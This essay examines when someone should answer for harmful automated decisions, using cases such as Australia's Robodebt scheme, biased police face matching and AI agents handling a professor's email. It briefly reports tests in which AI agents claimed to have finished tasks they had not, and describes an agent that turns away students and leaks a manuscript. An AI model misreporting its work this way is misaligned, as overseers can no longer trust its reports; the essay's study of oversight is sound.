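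How much harm does it take before anyone should step in at all? Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, takes up this question on the assumption that responsibility gaps exist. To fill a gap, in his sense, someone who isn't fully responsible for an outcome does what responsibility would otherwise have required, such as compensating the victims or apologising to them, and others can properly call on her to do it. This has costs. It places a burden on a person that the best theories of responsibility would not give her, it takes time and money, and it can turn into scapegoating. Da Silva therefore proposes that we should fill a gap only if six conditions hold:

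1. The gap arises where there is a threat of more than de minimis harm. A de minimis harm is one too small to call for any response.
2. We can't avoid the gap, or we have good reasons to let it arise.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would further a good that responsibility serves, such as redress or the giving of reasons.
5. There is a particular person or organisation that others can properly call on to do this.
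6. No acceptable alternative would achieve the same good.

Da Silva's condition about goods excludes prevention, which Mainz and colleagues include among the uses of a responsible person. If we hold people responsible only to make them more careful in future, Da Silva counts that as regulation, not as filling a gap.

Da Silva's example of a harm too small to need someone to answer for it is an AI tool that sets prices for film rentals. The tool meets market standards, but occasionally it learns to charge people up to a dollar more than the market would. The error doesn't last long, and nobody is plausibly responsible for it. A system for returning the money would cost far more than a dollar per customer, and apologies would cost even more. Da Silva thinks we should leave this responsibility gap alone.

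But the harm does not have to be enormous. In a case that Da Silva takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a scholar applying for tenure must be excellent in research, teaching and service. Each of three colleagues faults her on a different criterion and finds her excellent on the other two. All three therefore vote against her, although a separate vote on each criterion would have gone her way by two to one. She can't blame any one of them for their vote, but Pettit and Da Silva both think that someone should be accountable for the result. Da Silva thinks so even if the scholar soon finds another job.

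Da Silva also considers a harder case, the false alarms of Matthias's lung cancer system. These errors are easily bad enough to meet the threshold, and the responsibility gap is almost unavoidable because these patients would get no proper diagnosis without the system. The case is harder because it is difficult to find someone who can answer for the errors. A manufacturer could pay compensation, but its chief executive may never be able to explain an opaque system's diagnosis.

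There may not even be a manufacturer. Da Silva imagines separate teams that each build one component of a diagnostic tool, under a licence that requires them to name a person who will be responsible for errors. A lottery decides which team must choose, and that team votes for its least popular member, who had only helped out. The patients can now blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Da Silva considers a no-fault compensation scheme for medical AI a plausible alternative. If redress is all that the patients lack, the scheme removes the need to make someone responsible.

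For Da Silva, serious harm is only one of six conditions that must all be met before anyone in particular should fill a responsibility gap. Even when a diagnosis ruins a year of someone's life, the other conditions may not be met.

### A threshold is not a scale

Da Silva calls his condition about harm a "threshold marker". If the threshold were 20 euros, a refusal that costs someone 50 euros and one that makes her lose her home would both meet the condition, and it would treat them alike. One could also claim that answerability matters more the worse the outcome is, and so more for the lost home than for the lost 50 euros. Da Silva could accept this further claim, but he doesn't make it and his proposal doesn't depend on it.

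A government that accepted only the threshold would have no reason to spend more on finding someone to answer for the gravest decisions than for those just above the line. If it accepted only the scale, it would have some reason, however slight, to find someone to answer for a one-dollar overcharge.

Still, Da Silva's argument for a threshold seems to assume that the benefits of filling a gap grow with the harm, at least up to the threshold. He says that below it the drawbacks of filling a gap outweigh the benefits, because the benefits are probably minimal when the harm is small. But the benefits needn't keep growing at the same pace. The importance of an answer might rise steeply between a lost dollar and a lost home and then level off, because losing a home is already too serious to dismiss and little would change if the victim had lost her furniture too. The claim that an answer matters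 more when the outcome is worse would then apply mostly to harms smaller than the loss of a home.

Greater harm can also make a gap harder to fill. In another of Da Silva's cases, a team of physician-programmers develops an excellent diagnostic tool, and the government allows it on the market only if one member accepts responsibility for all the harm it does. Many patients benefit, while one person bears the risk. Da Silva thinks this would be unjust because the total compensation is so large, even if such an arrangement were acceptable for small risks. This is a strong objection to making one person pay, but a weaker objection to making her answer for the errors, since giving reasons for a hundred errors with the same cause is not a hundred times harder than giving them for one, although facing a hundred angry patients would still be hard.

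### One ruling, one policy or a million small charges

Whether a harm is trivial depends on what we are judging. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant 2,000 euros. Then 2,000 people lose 4 million euros between them:

100,000 × 0.02 × €2,000 = €4,000,000

If the film-rental company overcharged four million customers by a dollar each, they would lose four million dollars in all. Ignoring the exchange rate, that is as much as the 2,000 applicants lost, but hardly any of the customers would notice.

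Da Silva grants that many people would want someone to remedy a million-dollar harm, and that class actions plausibly exist for such cases. He needs only the weaker claim that some harms are too small to justify the burden of a response, so he doesn't try to say how many trivial losses make a serious one. That question is an instance of the sorites problem, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap.

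Part of the difficulty goes away if we ask someone to answer for the pricing policy rather than for each charge. No customer needs to know why she paid an extra dollar. But someone at the company let software set the prices and decided how often to check it, and those choices moved a million dollars from the customers to the company. A regulator can reasonably ask that person to explain them.

In the benefits office, both the rulings and the policy do serious harm. An applicant can ask why the office refused her claim, and the public can ask why the office accepts an error rate of 2%. Different people may have to answer these questions, because the official who refused the claim may know nothing about the error rate, and the minister who defends the error rate can't explain the refusal.

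It also matters whether the errors have a common cause. If 200 officials each make ten mistaken refusals for unrelated reasons, and each refusal costs somebody 2,000 euros, there are 2,000 mistaken judgments to account for. If one faulty rule produces all 2,000 refusals, adopting the rule was itself a mistaken decision, and it cost 4 million euros. Automation tends to replace many small decisions with one large one. The decision to install a machine can therefore be far graver than any decision an official made, even if the machine's individual rulings are no worse than an official's.

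### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government applied one faulty rule to several hundred thousand people. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits because they had under-reported their wages. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one.

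Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights works for someone with a steady wage. But a student might earn A$13,000 from July to December, then be out of work and claim benefits from January to June. She would truthfully report no income for those last 13 fortnights, but the software would calculate that she had earned A$500 in each of them. The department then asked people to explain such differences, and demanded repayment if they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips.

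The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of just under A$2,000 each, which is close to the loss in the invented benefits office.

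Refunds made up for only part of the harm. The government had repaid about A$708 million before the 2021 settlement, in which it agreed to pay another A$112 million. People who objected to the settlement told the court about hardship, anxiety, thoughts of suicide, and shame that the government had branded them welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that she said he did not owe.

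In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved a much larger settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. He said that no amount of money could be adequate. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if Robodebt contributed materially to the death. It also covers the roughly 52,000 people who received an unlawful demand but from whom the government recovered nothing. In 2021 they got no money because they had suffered no economic loss. Now they can claim a fixed A$1,000, but only if they show that the demand caused them economic loss or certain other kinds of loss. So even the later settlement compensates people only if the wrong harmed them.

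Administering these payments may cost up to A$60 million, or about 13 cents per dollar of compensation. That is reasonable here, but it suggests why nobody would run such a process to return a dollar to each film customer. Running, suspending and winding back Robodebt also cost taxpayers A$971 million, according to a royal commission estimate cited in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Spread across some 26 million Australians, that is less than A$40 each, a loss that few of them would have noticed.

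Establishing who could answer for all this took much longer. In 2021 Justice Murphy found that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then questioned many of them and, in a sealed part of its report, referred six people to the new anti-corruption commission.

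Almost three years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

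One of those four was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The Royal Commission had been more critical of him, but the anti-corruption commission did not accept that he should have seen that the proposal was misleading. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and he relied on his department's assurance that it needed no new legislation. The anti-corruption commission held that ministers are "ultimately responsible" when a department makes such a mistake, but not necessarily because they have failed personally. This is close to Kiener's idea of someone who must answer although she isn't to blame.

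All these findings concern the policy and what people said about it. None identifies a person who judged that the student in the example owed money, and in most cases there probably wasn't one. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would usually have contacted her and looked for other evidence, using an average only as a last resort. Robodebt used the average without having an officer look for other evidence first.

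Successful appeals did not change the policy either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government went on using it, so one person could win while the department sent the same demand to thousands of others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, a clear path to review of automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit them.

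Robodebt is an imperfect example of a responsibility gap. Such gaps are supposed to arise where everyone was careful, but the anti-corruption commission found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme, an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff. The software also wasn't a learning system. The case better fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's point that large organisations can make it hard to find a culprit even without AI.

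Robodebt gives some support to the view that worse outcomes make answerability more important. Most of the money had been refunded by 2021, but the demand for answers continued, whereas film-rental prices would be very unlikely to lead to a royal commission. But Robodebt was also unlawful, affected hundreds of thousands of people and was politically useful to the opposition. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that the government that set up the inquiry had promised one at the election. We can't tell from one scandal how much of the demand for answers came from the severity of the harm alone.

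### The instructions of an AI agent

AI agents pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission for each, which makes the bad decision even harder to identify. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a professor whose agent handles her correspondence. It answers messages, schedules meetings and declines requests, dozens of them an hour. Each refusal of a meeting has a decent reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, and some go without supervision. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each with a plausible reason to want it, until the confidential work has circulated widely.

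Few, if any, of these steps would clear Da Silva's threshold alone, because the harm comes from the pattern they form. Approving each step would save the professor little or no work compared with answering her own mail, but if she only reviews the totals afterwards, she may not find the problem until the students have already lost a term.

Baum and colleagues propose basing her answerability on the instructions she sets beforehand, which they call a normative agenda. It states the agent's goals, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it must weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then reviews what the agent has done over time and revises the agenda. If she discovers the agent has been turning students away, she may realise she never wrote down how much supervision matters to her.

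When something goes wrong, the students can ask whether her instructions protected what someone in her position has to protect, and whether she checked the results often enough for the risks involved. They can't sensibly ask why she declined a particular meeting, because the agent declined it. She might justify the pattern of decisions by showing that the agent ranked their requests correctly, or admit that the instructions were inadequate but plead that she could not reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener's account of strict answerability, hold that she owes an answer even if her instructions were good and she checked them conscientiously. If the agent failed to follow adequate instructions, its provider must answer too, and neither party's answerability reduces the other's.

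Badness plays a different role here than in the usual claim. The professor is answerable for any harm, slight or severe, that her position requires her to guard against, but the standard her answer has to meet rises with the risk. A quick look once a month may be enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, but not for one that decides who gets supervision.

The proposal suits harms that build up from trivial steps, because nobody needs an account of each step. It suits the benefits office less well, because a single wrong refusal there can be a disaster, and someone who says "my instructions were adequate" hasn't explained to an applicant why she lost her home. The agenda could require the agent to hand such cases to a person, but then the agent would no longer be deciding them.

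Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Robodebt had plenty of documents. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and ministers relied on it anyway. The tribunal's decisions gave the department the sort of evidence that an inspection should turn up, and it carried on. (The proposal covers a single person who supervises her agents, and Baum and colleagues leave institutions for later work.)

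Inspection also depends on reliable records. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. They think that current systems probably don't meet the technical requirements of their proposal, and that people should put off using any high-risk agent that can't meet them.

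## How probable an error is

The error probability of a decision is the chance that a decision of its kind is mistaken, but every decision belongs to many kinds. For example, if a benefits office refuses a student's claim in December, that is a refusal, a decision about a student and a decision made in a busy month. The office may err at a different rate for each kind, so we need to specify which kind we mean before we ask whether answerability matters more when errors are more probable.

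### Which errors, and out of how many

A refusal can be far more likely to be wrong than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a benefits office, and 9,000 of them are entitled to the money. The office wrongly refuses 270 of the entitled applicants and wrongly pays 30 of the other 1,000, so its error rate is 3% overall and in each group. But it has refused 1,240 people in total (270 who were entitled and 970 who weren't), so almost 22% of those holding a refusal letter were refused by mistake.

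Another office has the same applicants and also makes 300 mistakes, so its error rate is also 3%, but all of its mistakes are payments to people who aren't entitled to them. If the people who can demand an answer are mainly those wrongly refused, the first office owes 270 answers and the second owes none.

An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition and got one false match. That is fewer than two false matches per million faces. But for a passenger whom officers stop, the relevant rate is the share of matches that are false, which could be large even if the system matches almost nobody in the crowd.

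A system with a low average error rate can still fail often for one group. The National Physical Laboratory tested software that British police use to compare a suspect's photograph with custody photographs in a national database. Eastern Eye reports the false positive rates the laboratory found at a lower accuracy setting. A false positive rate is how often a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a match. The table applies those rates to 100,000 hypothetical searches for people who aren't in the database.

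| Group | Searches | False positive rate | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90,000 | 0.04% | 36 |
| Asian | 6,000 | 4% | 240 |
| Black | 4,000 | 5.5% | 220 |
| All | 100,000 | about 0.5% | 496 |

Of the 496 false matches, 460 come from a tenth of the searches. The rate for Black people is 5.5%, more than a hundred times the rate for white people. That 5.5% is itself an average, and the laboratory found particularly many false matches for Black women. A vendor could leave all this out and still truthfully say that only one search in 200 goes wrong. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has since said it has bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to the AI Incident Database.

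### Rates from live use

An error rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others. In a pilot scheme in Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. When the scheme began, the company said that the system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. But that figure came from 500 urgent care cases (Medical Economics, 2026), and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription.

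Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the scheme's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case, which brought the share of recommendations approved by at least one doctor to 97%. This second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only cases in which the first doctor hadn't agreed. The system did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought it overly cautious in 31% of those.

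Out of 100 requests, the system recommended about two renewals that neither doctor accepted, and it held back about nine that a doctor thought it could have let through. The more frequent error was easier to correct. Human Progress notes that patients whose requests were held back got a remote appointment with a human clinician, so they waited longer but could still get a renewal.

Officials reported in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. By that measure, it does about as well as another doctor would. But two doctors can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the system is right. The sample was also small, and the company's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*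 recorded no serious safety incidents, and the company rated none of the reported disagreements as worse than a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. In a pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. All caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. The Home Office then checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). If the sample was random, the true failure rate probably lies between 16% and 28%.

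Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 9%, though the checkers may have used a stricter standard than the one used in the pilot. The figure also doesn't mean that 22% of asylum decisions are wrong, because a caseworker can reach the right decision despite a faulty summary or make a mistake despite a perfect one. Without a comparable rate for summaries that caseworkers write themselves, we can't tell whether the tool has made matters worse.

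### Errors that nobody notices

Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries that the tool produced between April and July. The claimant knows best what she said, but she can't check the summary. As Illingworth explains, she may correct the record of her interview but isn't allowed to see the summary.

The chance that an error goes unnoticed can matter more than the chance that it happens. An office that made 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and caught 90% of them would leave 50 people with an uncorrected mistake. An office that made 100 mistakes in the same number of decisions but caught only 20% of them would leave 80, even though its error rate was a fifth as high.

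Some errors are also easier to detect than others. People tend to complain when they don't get their money, but may never find out that they got too much. In the second phase of the Utah scheme, the company will check only 10% of cases. If it picks them at random, there is a 90% chance that it won't check a given wrong renewal, and the patient may not notice anything odd about getting her usual pills.

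The people who are supposed to look for errors can also miss whole patterns of them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in the police's facial recognition software only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

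People can't ask for an answer about an error they don't know of, so where errors often go unnoticed, appointing someone to answer for individual decisions will do little by itself. It would help more to show people the material the office used to decide their cases, and to have someone answer for whether the office looks for its mistakes.

### More answers, or a stronger claim to one

An office that wrongly refuses 300 people owes a hundred times as many answers as one that wrongly refuses three, and it has more errors to prevent. But each of the 300 seems to have no stronger claim to an answer than each of the three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail because of a mistaken face match. Most of the known victims of such mistakes are not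 white. If errors are rarer for people like her, her claim to an explanation is hardly weaker.

A Black woman whom the same software misidentified would have more to complain about, because the police could have known that it often fails people like her. But this further complaint is about the choice of software, and Black women whom it never misidentified can make it too, since the police exposed them to the same risk. So it doesn't give her a stronger claim to an account of her own case.

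A low error rate can make it harder to get an answer. Someone who says that a system has wronged her will struggle to convince anybody if the system errs only once in 10,000 cases. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) mentions a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that was in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, blamed this on the long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated the system.

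Probability does matter when a government decides in advance where to employ people. Suppose an official's judgment costs 20 euros per claim, and there are 10,000 claims, for a total of 200,000 euros. If the officials get 300 claims wrong, the government pays about 667 euros for each mistake that someone can answer for. If they get three wrong, it pays more than 66,000 euros for each. Now suppose a machine decides and an official takes up a case only after a complaint, at 200 euros each. If only the victims complain, each answer costs 200 euros whether there are three victims or 300. It may be a poorer answer, since this official can defend or reverse the refusal but can't explain it as her own decision. A high error rate is therefore a better argument for having a person judge every claim than for having a person answer complaints.

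A high enough error rate is a reason not to use the procedure at all. If an office wrongly refuses four in ten of the people who are entitled to help, those people need a better procedure far more than someone to explain this one. The exception is a procedure that is often wrong but still the best available, such as Matthias's cancer system in places without a pathologist.

### How sure one has to be

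Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the worse an error would be, the less probable we may let it be. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. For Rudner, how strong it must be depends on how morally serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we would accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

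Some of Rudner's opponents replied that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave others to decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, which takes the same kind of decision. This answer is open to doubt, because people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a claim about how confident to be. But whoever is right about science, the benefits office can't just report a probability, because it has to pay or refuse.

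If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, an office that wants to minimise expected harm (error probability multiplied by harm) should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure that the applicant isn't entitled. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% leads to fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful payments. The badness of an error therefore affects its probability in any well-run procedure, because the people who run it will accept more of the milder error to make the worse one rarer. If the worse error is still the more common one, they may have set the wrong threshold, or they may lack good evidence.

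Somebody has to draw that line for a machine beforehand. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, applies Rudner's argument to machine learning, drawing on work by Koray Karaca. Developers choose whether to train a model to treat all errors as equally bad or to avoid some more than others. Users can shift the balance later. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British police forces complained that a more accurate version of their face-matching system gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. In effect, they accepted more false matches in return for more leads. Whether or not that was defensible, people made the decision, and they can explain it even if nobody can explain a particular match.

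### Checking a system that is nearly always right

Many offices have an overseer check a machine's decisions to catch its errors. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this works badly when the machine is reliable but not reliable enough. People who supervise such a system become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. An overseer who has seen the machine get 500 claims right has little reason to read the next one carefully. Experts are as prone to this as novices, and training does little to prevent it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching it for more than about half an hour.

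Less reliable systems keep people more alert. The danger is therefore greatest with systems that are right most of the time, and it largely disappears once a system is so good that there is almost nothing left to catch. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues accept only three ways of using such tools, which can be combined:

- An office may use a plainly imperfect tool, with great caution, if the tool contributes something people can't, such as patterns from a very large database. A person still has to work through the question herself.
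- An office may split the decision, automate only the parts that a machine does better than people, and give a person real work to do on the rest.
- An office may wait until a system can make the whole decision almost perfectly, or at least much better than a proficient human.

They add six principles for designing such arrangements. People and machines should have separate tasks, and each should do what it does best. They should be able to hand tasks to each other when both can do them competently. The tool should fit existing practice and adapt as its users' needs change. Designers should weigh all of this according to the context.

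Their example is a tool that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned to introduce in 2018. The corporation receives about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The tool can accept a simple claim but can't decline one, and it passes everything doubtful to the staff. So it can make wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals, which is what Rudner's argument would recommend if refusals are the worse error. (Staff who know that the tool didn't accept a claim may still read it with more suspicion.)

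Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as roughly the same standard, but a system can be better than humans and still far from perfect. They mention software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for legal experts. An overseer who approved all of its predictions would do better than the experts, but a quarter of the approved predictions would be wrong.

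The machine in Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's example is only as accurate as the officials, so it fails this condition. But it decides alone, so its accuracy doesn't depend on anyone checking it. The argument from complacency is a stronger objection when a government installs a less accurate machine and relies on an overseer to correct the extra errors.

Later studies mostly support the worry. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence. The model was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Seeing its answers made people considerably more accurate where it was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy where it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that unreliable tools keep people alert. Perhaps such tools are safer only when users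 can tell how unreliable they are.

Zerilli and colleagues see promise in "catch trials", in which an office deliberately inserts errors to keep its overseers alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, offers some support. Several participants checked later work more carefully after learning of a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived, so an office would presumably have to keep inserting errors. Participants also checked less when little was at stake, time was short or the code was too long to inspect. Overseers might therefore check grave decisions more carefully, provided they have time.

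The probability of an error may also depend on whether the person or the machine judges a case first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI makes a good second check because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. If a caseworker and a machine each miss 10% of problems, independently of each other, only 1% will get past both, but if the caseworker defers to the machine, 10% will. This is a reason for her to form a view before she sees the machine's, though Zerilli and colleagues say that such guidelines need more testing.

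Making overseers accountable may also help. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which participants were less inclined to follow an automated aid blindly if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other researchers have warned that this result is not conclusive. If it holds up, accountability would improve an overseer's attention most where errors are rare and easy to miss. The claim about critical decisions suggests instead that accountability matters most where errors are common.

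## How complex the decision is

Mainz and colleagues name complexity as the third factor that makes a decision critical, but they don't say what makes a decision complex. People call a decision complex for at least four reasons: it takes many steps, it depends on many facts that affect one another, it requires weighing conflicting values, or the machine or organisation that makes it is hard to understand.

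### What belongs to the decision

Suppose an official has to compare 26 fortnightly payslips with an income limit. That takes many steps, but each is trivial and none depends on the others. If she gets each one right 99.9% of the time, she gets all 26 right about 97.4% of the time. Adding more payslips makes a mistake more likely but doesn't seem to change anything else.

Interacting facts are harder because nobody can deal with them one at a time. Whether the office counts a partner's income may depend on whether the couple live together, and counting it may change their housing supplement, which may push them over a different limit. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It doesn't regard 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.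 Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem reveals another.

An official can also know all the facts and still not know what to do, because the values at stake conflict. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) explains this with an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose someone is choosing between working as a musician, which she would enjoy more, and as an accountant, which would make her more secure. Neither job seems better overall. But they aren't equally good either, because if they were, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice, and it may well not. Chang calls such options "on a par". There is no right answer to discover, so the chooser has to commit to one of the values.

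Kozlovski argues that we shouldn't hand such choices to a machine, and that their structure is what matters rather than their stakes. After all, we already let AI systems trade stocks, decide on loans and drive cars. That we allow this doesn't show that we should, however, and the stakes could affect how much an answer matters even if they don't settle who should decide. The argument also suits choices about one's own life better than it suits a benefits office. An official who decides whether a stranger's savings should count against him isn't shaping her own life. Still, Kozlovski asks the same question about societies, which may put the worst off first or those who would benefit most, and a benefits office takes a position on that whether it means to or not. (Choices between options on a par need not be tragic ones, in which every option does serious harm.)

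The opacity of a machine and the number of people involved in an organisation are features of whoever or whatever decides, not of the decision. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that machine-learning systems can reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs less certain. They also mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci saw in bureaucracies and companies. But a single official working without a machine may have to decide something as complex as whether a child should stay with her parents. And if opacity made a decision more complex, an office could make its decisions more critical by buying an opaque machine.

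### Two refusals with the same risk

Complexity may matter in its own right, or only because complex decisions go wrong more often. We can test which by comparing two mistaken refusals that carry the same risk.

Marta earns 1,450 euros a month, below the limit of 1,600, but the office misreads her income as 1,950 and refuses her claim. Jonas earns 1,700 euros, but the law lets the office waive the limit in cases of hardship. He is paying off a funeral and supporting a disabled brother, though he has some savings, which he wants to keep for a new boiler. The office decides he can manage and refuses his claim. Both lose 2,000 euros and fall equally far behind with the rent, and the office gets 3% of each kind of decision wrong.

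In Jonas's case, the 3% figure depends on what counts as an error. If paying and refusing were on a par, neither could be a mistake. We therefore define an error as a decision that a panel of experienced officials would unanimously reverse, and we assume they would reverse this one. A more lenient panel would find a different error rate, whereas anyone with the payslips would find the same rate for claims like Marta's.

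Marta will probably notice the error, because the refusal letter gives her income as 1,950 euros. In Jonas's letter, the office says it found no hardship, and he may never learn that a panel would have disagreed. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions of each kind, with 300 errors in each. If somebody catches 90% of the misread forms but only 30% of the misjudged hardship claims, 30 misreadings and 210 misjudgments remain uncorrected.

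This is a difference in risk rather than a separate effect of complexity, since most of the lasting harm comes from errors that nobody corrects. The risks would be equal if we compared the 300 misjudgments with 2,100 misreadings, because each group leaves 210 errors uncorrected. If we have already counted uncorrected errors, giving complexity extra weight for hiding errors would count them twice.

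Marta's refusal is also easier to contest than Jonas's. She can send in her payslip, and any clerk can correct the mistake without knowing who made it. Jonas has no document that proves him right, so he has to argue, and to do that he needs to know whether the office overestimated his savings, overlooked his brother, or thinks that people should pay for funerals themselves. A panel could decide his claim afresh and give him the money, so part of this difference is again about which errors go uncorrected.

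The remaining difference is in the reasons behind the refusals. Marta was refused because someone misread a digit, which explains her case completely, and nobody would now want to defend the grounds for refusing her. Jonas can ask why his savings counted for more than his brother's needs, and only someone who weighed them, or chose how to weigh them, can give him the reasons. **He could reasonably ask this even if the refusal had been correct.** So could every other hardship claimant whom the office rightly refused, whereas someone whose income is over the limit can check the refusal herself.

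So complexity seems to matter in its own right, but only when it consists in conflicting values. If Jonas's claim had depended on twenty interacting tax rules instead, the explanation might be that the office misapplied one of them, and an expert or a program could find that out for him. This also slightly changes the claim about critical decisions. That claim is about having someone responsible when a decision goes wrong, but Jonas needs the reasons before he can tell whether his did.

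### Longer tasks and the chance of failure

Complexity also raises the probability of error, and some measurements of AI bear on this. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. These hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster.

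A simple model suggests what this implies for tasks of other lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate. One rationale is that a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. An agent's chance of success then halves with every additional 27 hours of human work, much as a radioactive substance decays. For a task of t hours:

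chance of success = 2^(−t/27)

This gives about 97% for a task of one hour, 81% for eight hours and 25% for 54 hours.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR's own method is to fit a logistic curve to the results. If we assume a ratio of five for a model with a 27-hour horizon, such a curve gives noticeably different results:

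| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 74% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 36% |

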